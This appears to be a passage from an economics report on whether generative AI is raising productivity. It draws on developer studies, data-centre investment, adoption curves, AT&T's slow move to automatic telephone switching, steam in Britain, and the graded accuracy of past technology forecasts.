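A second survey of executives is less encouraging about the present. TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026), a news summary and so a weaker source, reports that about 70% of firms used AI but 80% reported no effect on productivity. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years. That is nearly half a percentage point a year, about what computers contributed in the late 1990s, though the news summary treats it as tiny.

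### From written code to finished software

AI should have helped most in software by now, since developers adopted it early and the models are very good at programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study had records of when each developer used AI, and compared AI users with similar developers before and after adoption.

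Coding activity, measured by the number of changes developers saved, rose further with each generation of AI tools. Tools that complete a line of code raised it by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

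Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and get the product to customers. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean the two must be used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so 0.25 means extra AI is a poor replacement for missing human work.

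A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect is. Let *c* be the amount of coding and *h* the amount of other human work, each equal to 1 before AI arrives, and suppose both matter equally at the start. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is:

output = (½ × c⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

If coding rises by 180%, *c* becomes 2.8 and, with *h* unchanged, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26%. In this example, developers already have nearly all the benefit they can get from faster coding, so further gains have to come from the other work.

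The equal weights are an assumption, and a different split would change the ceiling. The elasticity could also change, because it reflects how teams worked with the tools of the study period, and AI can increasingly test and review code as well as write it. Similarly, the first factories to install electric motors kept their overhead shafts, and measurements taken then would have greatly understated what motors could do. App marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

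Frey is more pessimistic and thinks checking will remain the obstacle. He contrasts two studies. In one, an AI assistant raised the output of customer support staff by about 14% on standardised tasks where mistakes were easy to spot. In the other, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI because they spent so much time prompting, waiting and correcting. The second study used tools from early 2025, and the GitHub study found large effects from later tools, which suggests the 19% figure is out of date as a measure of coding speed. Frey's wider point about checking still holds, because it also fits the small rise in releases.

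### Building data centres and using AI

AI has affected GDP much more through construction than through its use. When a company builds a data centre, the work counts as investment in GDP immediately, even if nobody ever uses the computers. Imported equipment does not add to GDP, so a $10 billion data centre that includes $6 billion of foreign-made servers raises GDP by $4 billion.

The net boost is hard to measure because the national accounts have no line for AI. Soto and colleagues added up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracted an estimate of imports. This spending contributed meaningfully to GDP growth from 2025 to early 2026, but the contribution varied a lot between quarters because imports sometimes offset much of it. The total is only a rough guide, since it also includes ordinary software and office computers. Econbrowser likewise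 describes very strong AI investment in the third quarter of 2026 but a more modest net effect.

A boom in data-centre construction does not automatically raise productivity, because it adds hours worked as well as output. During construction, output per hour rises only if the builders' work is worth more per hour than the average job. Once the data centre is running, its owner has more capital per worker, which raises output per hour but not total factor productivity (TFP). If customers got more from AI than they paid for it, both output per hour and TFP would rise.

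A large build-up of equipment would produce the gap that Abdelrahman and Foerster found between output per hour and TFP. They also interpret the gap as a sign that workers have better tools but that efficiency has not improved more broadly so far.

Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, made the same distinction in November 2026. He said that the buildout was currently raising demand and inflation, and that productivity gains might lower prices "in the future", but he gave no date (Schneider 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). Carollo and colleagues find that prices of memory chips and some other inputs have risen enough to push up overall inflation. The computer boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, came with rapidly falling prices. Computing on the leading AI chips has also become much cheaper, but expensive memory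 offsets some of the savings.

AI investment could also stop before the productivity gains arrive. Business spending on computers fell in 2001, yet output per hour kept growing quickly for three more years. A fall in data-centre construction would lower GDP immediately, but it would not by itself show that AI had failed to make users more productive.

### Jobs and pay

US employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026 and cut jobs in November (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*). Output growth has exceeded employment growth by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, so fast growth with little hiring does not necessarily mean that machines are replacing people.

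Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of harm to early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that firms are hiring fewer young workers rather than laying off current ones. National unemployment figures would be slow to show this, just as they were a poor guide to what happened to coal miners in the 1950s.

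Workers have received little of the recent productivity gain. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.4% but hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation. Labour's share of nonfarm business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Wassily Leontief worried about this kind of outcome in 1966. But the share has been declining gradually since about 2000, so AI cannot have caused most of the fall.

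### The Brynjolfsson and Gordon bet

Brynjolfsson's bet with Robert Gordon is one of the few forecasts about AI and productivity with a number and a date. Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity in private nonfarm business grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. The stake is $400, though Brynjolfsson told Marketplace (2025) that he considered it more of a "reputational bet".

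Brynjolfsson is well ahead. With growth of 2.3% a year so far and a little over three years left, he loses only if growth averages less than about 0.8% from now on. Even a return to the 1.1% of the 2010s would leave the decade's average at about 1.9%.

Data revisions are the main threat to his lead. If they lowered growth to date from 2.3% to 2.0%, he would need about 1.4% a year for the rest of the decade, close to the 2007–19 average. A revision of that size is possible, but the bureau has already revised the figures for the early 2020s several times.

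Gordon would probably lose the productivity bet in that case, but this would not necessarily show that he was wrong about AI. The 1.8% threshold is below the 2.2% average since 1947, so anyone who expected growth to return to its long-run average would have sided with Brynjolfsson in 2020, without considering AI. Productivity growth over the decade also reflects a pandemic, an investment boom and whatever else started the pickup before generative AI spread. Brynjolfsson could also lose the bet and still be right about AI, if firms spent the late 2020s reorganising and the gains came after 2029.

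A bet about AI would need to compare industries or firms that use it heavily with those that don't, and to fix the groups in advance. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity growth in the most exposed industries pulls further ahead of the rest. Those industries were already growing faster before 2022, so the bet would have to specify how much the gap should widen and by when.

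## How long adoption takes

Brynjolfsson's bet with Gordon has an end date, but most forecasters say only that the gains from AI will come once firms have adopted it. Economists have measured how long adoption takes for technologies from seed corn to mobile phones.

### Hybrid corn and the logistic curve

Much of this research builds on Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*. Hybrid seed gave American farmers better harvests than older varieties, and Griliches tracked the share of corn land planted with it in each state and in smaller districts. Almost everywhere, the share rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared a limit. He described each S-shaped path with a logistic curve:

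share = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r is the rate of adoption per year, t is the date and m is the date at which the share reaches half the ceiling. Griliches could then describe the differences between regions with three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it went and where it levelled off. Iowa's farmers started earlier than Alabama's and switched faster. Griliches traced late starts to delays in breeding hybrids suited to an area and in seed companies entering it, so farmers were not solely responsible for them.

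When adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year. At a rate of 0.15, that percentage is about 16%, and adoption takes about 29 years (4.4 divided by the rate) to rise from 10% to 90%. The curve is popular with forecasters because they can calculate the rate from just two observations.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, identifies two main explanations for the S shape. In one, people learn about a technology from those who already use it, so adoption is fastest when there are many users to learn from and many non-users left to persuade. In the other, firms differ in size and skills, and each adopts when the technology becomes worthwhile for it. The two explanations can produce nearly identical curves but lead to different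 forecasts. If adoption spreads by learning, it should continue by itself, but if it depends on falling costs, it can stop when costs stop falling.

### How well the curve predicts

Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power for American factory machines in 1899 and about 50% in 1919. The ratio of electric to other power rose from 1:19 to 1:1, or about 16% a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 4.4:1 in 1929, making the electric share 81%. The recorded share was 78%.

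That is a good forecast, but it depends on the data points used. With the more exact figure of 53% for 1919, the prediction for 1929 is 84%. A forecaster in 1909 would have done much worse. The share had reached 25% by then, which implies a rate of 0.185 and predicts 68% for 1919 and 93% for 1929, both 15 percentage points too high.

The same method can be tried on computers and the internet, using US government surveys of workers collected by Esposito and Zhang. Each row of the table gives a prediction of a later observation, based on two early ones and an assumed ceiling of 100%.

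| | Observations used | Rate | Prediction | Recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electric motors (share of factory power) | 5% in 1899, 50% in 1919 | 0.15 | 81% in 1929 | 78% |
| Computers (share of workers) | 25% in 1984, 46% in 1993 | 0.10 | 71% in 2003 | 56% |
| Internet at work (share of workers) | 16% in 1997, 42% in 2001 | 0.33 | 59% in 2003 | 42% |

All three predictions are too high. The computer prediction was most likely wrong because of the ceiling, since many jobs in 2003 did not involve working at a screen. Internet use at work did not rise between 2001 and 2003, a period of recession and weak hiring. That pause was probably temporary, but there was no sign of it in the earlier figures.

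### Fitting the curve to AI at work

The best data for a similar forecast about AI come from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who ask employed Americans aged 18 to 64, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share who said yes rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026).

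Those two observations are 1.75 years apart, so the rate is 0.29 and the share would reach 80% in late 2031. Esposito and Zhang date the first figure to mid-2024. Counting the gap as two years lowers the rate to 0.25 and moves the date to the second half of 2032. But the share fell to 31.0% in late 2024 before rising, which suggests the starting figure was a little high. Fitting a curve to all eight quarterly figures gives a rate of 0.35 and a date around the start of 2031. Starting from the late-2024 low gives a rate of 0.40 and a date in early 2030.

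The same short series therefore gives dates more than two years apart, even when every curve assumes that all workers will eventually use AI. If the ceiling is 60% instead, a curve through the first and last observations has a rate of 0.51 and never reaches 80%. Halfway through the period, the 60% and 100% curves differ by only about half a percentage point, far too little for a survey to detect. Two years of data can't show where adoption will level off, and the earlier cases suggest that forecasts assuming 100% predict adoption that is too fast.

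AI could also be adopted faster than computers were, because most offices need no new equipment to use it and the models keep getting better at tasks they used to fail. Workers who found them useless in 2024 may find them useful in 2028. The logistic curve doesn't account for such improvements because it assumes the technology stays the same.

This measure also counts a worker who asks for help with one email the same as someone who delegates most of a day's programming. In a Gallup poll for the second quarter of 2026, 52% of US workers said they used AI in their jobs, but only 30% used it frequently and 15% daily (Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026)). An adoption curve for daily use would be at a much earlier stage. The measure could even fall while AI was spreading, for example if a company replaced clerks who used AI with software that worked unsupervised.

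Adoption by firms is lower, and the measured rate depends heavily on what the survey asks. Esposito and Zhang report that 3.7% of US employers used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10% did by October 2025. The Census Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and the first share it recorded was 17%. The new wording raised the share by about as much as the previous two years of growth had. By October 2026, the share on the broader question was 24%.

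### Four technologies at the same age

Comparing AI with earlier technologies at the same age requires a start date for each. Esposito and Zhang date each technology from what they call the first usable product. They choose the 1896 power line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo for electricity, the Apple II and its rivals in 1977 for the personal computer, and the commercial opening in 1995 for the internet. For generative AI, they choose GPT-2, an early text model that OpenAI announced in February 2019.

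| Age | Electric motors | Computers | Internet | Generative AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 6 years | | | 26% to 42% | 33% |
| 7 to 8 years | 10% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| 12 to 13 years | 25% | 37% | | |
| 16 years | | 46% | | |
| 23 to 26 years | 53% | 56% | | |

By this measure, AI has spread at work about as fast as the internet and more than twice as fast as computers. But the columns measure different things, since the electricity figures are shares of factory power and the others are shares of workers. The computer figures also include people who used mainframe terminals, which were in workplaces before personal computers went on sale, so they overstate PC adoption.

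GPT-2 is a debatable choice because hardly anyone used it for work, whereas hobbyists and small businesses bought the Apple II. Esposito and Zhang also date an earlier scientific breakthrough and a later mass-market standard, so the comparison can be repeated from those dates. The next table shows how many years each technology took to reach about 45%. The figures for electricity are interpolated between 1909 and 1919.

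| Clock starts with | Electric motors | Computers | Generative AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakthrough | 34 (Edison's power station, 1882) | 22 (microprocessor, 1971) | 13.5 (AlexNet, 2012) |
| First usable product | 20 (Niagara, 1896) | 16 (Apple II and rivals, 1977) | 7 (GPT-2, 2019) |
| Mass-market standard | | 12 (IBM PC, 1981) | 3.5 (ChatGPT, 2022) |

AI spread 1.6 times as fast as computers when measured from each technology's breakthrough, which for AI was AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose success set off the boom in machine learning. The figure rises to 3.4 times when the count starts from their mass-market products, so a writer can roughly double AI's apparent lead by choosing the later start.

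The choice of start date matters even more for the internet. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) write in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption level AI reached in two, which implies counting AI's years from around the release of ChatGPT. With Esposito and Zhang's start dates, the two technologies spread at about the same speed. Anthropic sells AI models, so it benefits from the more dramatic comparison, but starting with ChatGPT is reasonable for measuring how fast people take up a product they can easily use.

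OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. Counted from that first commercial use, AI took about six years to reach 45% of workers, close to the internet's six years to reach 42%. Most AI users already owned the computers, phones and internet connections they needed, which gave AI an advantage. The internet had a smaller version of the same advantage, since about half of workers already used a computer in 1995.

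### How long technologies take to reach a country

Four technologies are too few to establish a trend. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), the best-known larger study, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. In the 2008 working version, the average was 47 years, higher than the median of 35 because of some very long lags (Comin and Hobijn, 2008).

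Comin and Hobijn's "adoption lag" is the time from a technology's invention until it arrives in a country, not until half the population or half of firms use it, so "arrival lag" is a clearer name. Nobody recorded most of the arrival dates, so Comin and Hobijn inferred them from how use grew later. Use typically grows fast just after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so if Japan's fleet of steam and motor ships was growing faster than Argentina's, Japan had probably started later. This method dates the arrival of these ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

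The method often fails, and for 394 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology it dated the technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. Comin and Hobijn dropped these and a few imprecise estimates, which left 836. The average is therefore useful for studying long-run patterns but not precise enough to date any particular country's adoption.

Technologies invented a decade later had an average adoption lag 4.3 years shorter, and this rate was almost the same before and after 1950. An earlier paper by Comin and Hobijn found that diffusion sped up markedly after the Second World War, so the general trend towards faster adoption is more certain than the timing of the acceleration.

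Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The table shows some of their averages.

| Technology | Dated from | Average arrival lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
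| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The fall from 51 years to two exaggerates the change because the counts start at different stages. The count for the telephone starts with its invention, but the count for 4G starts with the first commercial service, in Norway, after years of development. The count for solar power starts with a laboratory cell in 1954, when the electricity it produced was far too expensive for ordinary use. The count for electric cars starts with a General Motors prototype, although people drove electric cars before the First World War.

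The average lag for recent technologies also leaves out countries that haven't adopted them yet. The 4G data end in 2023, so a country that gets its first network in 2035 can't raise the average, while the telephone data include countries that waited a century. This must account for some of the decline in average lags, but it can't explain why computers reached half the countries studied within 15 years while railways took about a century.

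Much of the acceleration comes from poorer countries catching up. Fink and colleagues estimate that for each year later a technology was invented, the arrival lag is 1.2% shorter in developing economies but only 0.7% shorter in advanced ones. At 0.7% a year, the lag takes about a century to halve. They find a much faster decline among technologies invented after 1990, but for advanced economies that result is based on only 12 observations, all for mobile networks. The long-run evidence for faster arrival is therefore weaker for countries like the United States than for the world as a whole.

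The technologies that spread slowly, such as solar power and electric cars, required new factories, equipment or charging stations, whereas 4G worked with an existing industry and with customers who already had phones. Generative AI resembles 4G in this respect when an office worker uses a chatbot, but a robot that needs a redesigned warehouse is more like an electric car.

### Arrival and intensity of use

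*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measured when 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries and, separately, how intensively each country used them. Two countries can both have telephones, for example, when one has a phone in every home and the other has one in every village. The average arrival lag was 42 years. Once a technology had arrived, non-Western countries used it about 47% as intensively as Western ones.

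Poor countries lagged less behind rich ones in adopting newer technologies than older ones, but the gap in how intensively they used them widened. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in when technologies arrived explain a significant part of the growing income gap between countries in the 19th century, and differences in how intensively countries used them explain its growth in the 20th.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the differences between countries shrank by about 4% a year for a typical technology, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. The two sets of findings can partly be reconciled, because countries may slowly converge in their use of each technology while a new one opens another gap. Fink and colleagues' 4G result is much weaker evidence of convergence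 than it looks. They estimate that developing countries use 4G at 135% of the intensity of advanced ones, but their data count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that adoption stops following a logistic curve once the measure includes how intensively people use a technology. This is because use can keep growing after everyone has adopted it, as when people make more calls after every home has a telephone. Similarly, the amount of work each worker gives AI could grow for decades, even though the share of workers who use it has a ceiling.

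AI has already reached most countries, but some use it far more than others. Appel and colleagues found that in 2025, Singapore's share of Anthropic's Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times. Use per working-age person was therefore about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India. These figures cover only one company's product, so the gap in overall AI use could be quite different.

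### Ninety years of telephone switching

The slowest part of adoption often comes after a firm knows about the technology and can afford it. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) studies an extreme example at AT&T, which dominated American telephone service for most of the 20th century.

Early telephone calls went through operators, who connected them by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that could do this work in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones 30 years later, in Norfolk, Virginia. Dial service covered 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The company replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island off California.

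Many common explanations for slow adoption do not apply to AT&T, which had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had been testing automatic switches since the early 1900s. It also had a strong reason to replace operators, because manual switching became slower and more expensive as cities grew and the number of possible connections multiplied. A network of 45,000 subscribers has over a billion. AT&T worried that it would eventually need most of the young women in American cities as operators, and its engineers expected mechanical switching to reduce the number of operators needed by 70% to 80%.

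AT&T was slow to adopt mechanical switches partly because its first tests found no real savings, and the switches did not match its operators' speed and accuracy until the 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the rest of the business was an equally serious obstacle, because the company had built nearly everything around operators. The machines only connected calls, while operators also timed them, wrote the tickets for customers' bills, looked up numbers, helped in emergencies and dealt with people who had dialled or been given a wrong number.

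AT&T therefore had to change much more than the switchboard. It rewired exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings. It supplied new telephones and directories, hired mechanics, and used newspapers, radio and film previews to teach customers to dial. Regulators had to approve any change in prices. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, but a dial had only numbers, so engineers printed letters beside the digits to let callers dial the first letters of the name.

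These changes explain the wait before 1919 better than the 59 years that followed. By 1919, AT&T had a working system that it could copy from city to city. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the rollout, but not for long enough to explain such a delay. Feigenbaum and Gross find that the savings from dial service were large in big cities but fell quickly in smaller places, where a few operators could handle the calls. Dial service spread further as the equipment improved and towns grew.

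Some independent telephone companies installed Strowger's switches early in small rural exchanges because they could not easily staff a switchboard all night. Without the switches, they often had no way to offer service after dark. The same technology can therefore be worth buying in different places for different reasons, so it is hard to predict the order of adoption from size alone.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, so it may have faced less pressure to change than a competitive firm would. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this explains the delay, because regulators let the company earn a return on new equipment, which gave it a reason to invest. Still, the case can't show how quickly competition would have forced AT&T to change.

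In 1940, amid congressional hearings on technological unemployment, a witness or official warned that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" in "a few years". The forecast was right about the direction, but completion took 38 years. A logistic curve through the 1930 and 1940 figures would have been much more useful. With a growth rate of 0.12 per year, it reaches 90% around 1955 and 99% around 1976, about two years before the actual finish. Forecasters who see rapid growth in the middle of a logistic curve often forget how long the last few percent take.

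AT&T completed the change 89 years after the invention, but by the same logistic curve, it had converted half of its system only about 17 years after its first installation.

### Faster first use and slower reorganisation

Hybrid corn spread quickly partly because farmers could plant it without changing much else. Feigenbaum and Gross contrast AT&T with hybrid corn and with vaccines and antibiotics, which doctors could adopt without reorganising medicine. Some technologies still require few other changes and others require many, so an average lag is a poor guide to a new technology without knowing how much else has to change.

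People have probably become faster at starting to use new technologies. The cross-country data support this even after allowing for their faults, and AI reached its first 45% of workers sooner than computers did, whichever starting date is used. Esposito and Zhang also find that the time from breakthrough to first usable product fell from 14 years for electricity to six for computing and AI. But the next step, from usable product to mass-market standard, took about four years for both the PC and AI. These intervals are suggestive at best, because there are so few cases and the dates are debatable.

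The evidence that firms reorganise faster is much weaker. American factories took about 37 years from their first electric motor to the productivity surge of the 1920s. For computers, the delay was more than 40 years measured from the first commercial machines, which is no improvement, but 18 years measured from the Apple II, about half the delay for electric motors. German factories' progress with Industry 4.0 slowed after 2018, even though the technology was on sale and widely advertised. Individual firms took five to seven years to get the full gains from computers, but there is no comparable figure for electric motors.

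AI might speed up its own adoption. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the idea that AI could work out how to use the new technology, as skilled workers did in earlier transitions. At AT&T, it might have designed the numbering system sooner or shortened the engineering studies. It would have helped less with wiring thousands of exchanges, getting regulators to approve new prices or persuading customers to dial for themselves.

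Employers seem to be starting to catch up with their staff in adopting AI. In the Gallup poll, the share of US employees who said their organisation had adopted AI tools rose from 41% to 47% between the first and second quarters of 2026. Gallup notes that adoption by organisations had previously grown more slowly than individual use. However, an employer can adopt a tool by buying a subscription without changing how its staff work, just as a mill could electrify by putting one motor in the basement. Researchers could measure reorganisation better by asking the same firms over several years which jobs, procedures and products they had changed.

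## How large the gains were and how forecasts erred

Electric motors and computers spread through American workplaces at broadly similar speeds, but recent estimates suggest that computing added about four times as much to annual productivity growth at its peak. Forecasters therefore need evidence on how large past gains were as well as how long adoption took, and steam has the longest record.

### Steam in Britain

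James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and popular accounts of the Industrial Revolution give steam a leading role. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, tested this with the growth-accounting method that Oliner and Sichel had used for computers. The table gives his estimates of how many percentage points steam added to annual growth in British labour productivity.

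| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

In 1830 Britain's steam engines supplied about 160,000 horsepower, the same as its water wheels, and made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. Early engines burned so much coal that water power stayed cheaper for many users. Newcomen's engines burned about 30 pounds of coal an hour per horsepower, Watt's 12.5, and the high-pressure engines of the mid-19th century only five. Textile mills could not run high-pressure engines economically until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Crafts (2004) dates steam's greatest effect to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

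Steam power per worker grew 3.9% a year in both 1800–30 and 1870–1910. In the earlier period, income from the engines was only 0.4% of national income, so the extra power added about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth. That share was 2.2% in the later period, and the same growth in steam power added 0.09 points.

Crafts calculated the benefit of cheaper steam separately. A horsepower cost a typical mill £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, in constant prices. The saving across the 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910 was about £38 million, or 1.8% of GDP. That is another 0.05 percentage points a year over the forty years.

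Railways supplied about two thirds of the gains from steam in the years when those gains were largest, but the first major line opened only in 1830. Someone in 1800 could have correctly predicted large gains from steam while wrongly expecting most of them to come from mines and cotton mills.

These estimates leave out spillovers, meaning gains in other industries that the engines' owners did not collect. Spillovers were probably small at first, because inventors had developed the famous textile machines for other kinds of power. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, calculated an upper limit by crediting steam with all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860. That would add 0.22 percentage points a year, which is large compared with the estimates for the years before 1830 but still modest for a technology said to have remade the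 economy.

Historians overestimated the early gains too. The economist W. W. Rostow's picture of a sudden British "take-off" dominated the subject fifty years ago. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, report that a 1981 estimate put British total factor productivity growth at 1.45% a year in 1800–30, while the current estimate is 0.37%. The older figure was higher partly because early measures of industrial output gave far too much weight to cotton, which was growing very fast.

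### The cases side by side

The next table compares steam with the other cases. Historians made the claim about steam in hindsight, while people living through the change made the others. The peak contributions for electricity and information technology come from Crafts and Woltjer. The figure for the automation scare covers only computers.

| Case | Headline claim | Outcome | Productivity lag | Peak contribution to annual growth |
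| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam, Britain | A sudden "take-off" | Gains came after 1830 | About 80 years from Watt's engine | 0.38 pp (1850–70) |
| Factory electricity, US | 20–30% more output in converted plants | Output per hour up 120%, 1899–1929 | About 37 years | 0.37 pp (1920s, disputed) |
| Automation, US | Mass unemployment | 3.5% unemployment in 1969 | No surge followed | Under 0.1 pp (1959–73) |
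| Computers, US | An office revolution by 1995 | Equipment arrived, growth stayed slow | 18 to over 40 years | 0.77 pp (1974–95) |
| New Economy | World output doubling every 12 years | Output rose 2 to 2.5 times in 25 years | As for computers | 1.50 pp (US, 1995–2004) |
| Industry 4.0, Germany | 15–25% productivity gain by 2025 | About 5%, from all causes | No rise by 2025 | None detected |
| Generative AI, US | A productivity "harvest" has begun | 2.3% growth since 2019, little of it clearly due to AI | Not yet known | Small so far |

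Electricity is the only technology in the table whose output gains exceeded the headline claim, and that claim was about individual plants. The forecasts for whole economies or industries were too high.

### What a general purpose technology adds at its height

At their height, the three best-studied general purpose technologies added between about 0.4 and 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, with steam and electricity at the bottom of that range and information technology at the top.

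The figure for electricity is the least certain. Crafts put it at 0.98 points a year for the 1920s in a 2001 paper, at 0.64 in a later set of slides (*How Does Technological Progress Impact Work?*), and at 0.37 in a 2021 article with Woltjer. The 2001 estimate assumed, based on work by David and Wright, that new factory layouts had raised TFP growth in manufacturing by 2.4 points a year, or about 0.7 points for the whole economy. Later estimates were lower both for that effect and for the contribution of the electrical equipment itself. The true figure may well be above 0.37, because a method that compares industries misses any gain they all shared.

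The figure for information technology covers a broader group of products, including computers, software and communications equipment. American statisticians also adjust computer prices for quality, but nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimated that this adjustment raised the measured contribution of information technology by almost 0.2 points before 1995. Even without the adjustment, that contribution is well above steam's. When Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were missing from the productivity statistics, information technology was already adding about twice as much to growth as steam had in its best decades. Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected so much so soon.

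Small annual contributions can add up to a large gain. By Crafts and Woltjer's figures, eighty years of gains from steam had made British labour productivity about 28% higher by 1910 than it would otherwise have been. Information technology raised American labour productivity by about 41% between 1974 and 2012, a larger gain in less than half the time.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

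Case studies cover only a few forecasts, which a writer can choose to suit an argument, but several researchers have graded whole collections. The best known is the list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called "very likely" in 1967. Krugman reread that list before predicting that the internet would disappoint.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade each of Kahn and Wiener's predictions independently. A grade of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 3 meant something that had not happened yet, and 5 meant the judge wondered what they had been thinking. About 45% of the predictions had an average grade of 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate.

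The judges gave their highest ratings to predictions of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. Two of the four lowest-rated predictions were about human hibernation. Predictions about computers and communication were about 80% accurate, so those in the other eight fields must have been less than 45% accurate overall.

Because the judges' scores were averaged, a prediction could fail even if most of the panel thought it excellent. If five judges gave it 1 and three gave it 4, it would average 2.1 and fail. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement among judges. One prediction was "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which could describe many different developments.

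Whether 45% is a bad score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, looked for evidence of their confidence in the book. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree about 90–95% of them. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five, or probabilities of roughly 17% to 83%. If the innovations on the first list were all more likely than that, Kahn and Wiener must have given each one a probability above 83%.

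On this reading, they were far too confident. Untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a hard general-knowledge question are right 70–80% of the time, well above 45%. But they also wrote in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. And because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 items, it is hard to tell how difficult the list was.

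### Larger collections of forecasts

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 300 forecasts and tested nine attributes that might affect accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate, and quantitative methods beat qualitative ones overall. But experts' predictions came true most often when the date is ignored, so expert judgement seems best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods for predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, for reasons that were not clear from the data.

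A follow-up by the same research group covered economics, population, energy and the environment as well as technology. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, including Kahn and Wiener's book. Eight were too vague or otherwise unsuitable. Researchers checked 435 of the rest and lacked the time or reliable information to check the others. Forecasts about the economy were the least accurate, and forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion.

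A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A prediction made in 1990 for 2000 could therefore be off by up to three years, and one made in 1967 for the same date by about ten. Mullins found that very long forecasts did no worse than ten-year ones, but this rule allowed them much larger errors.

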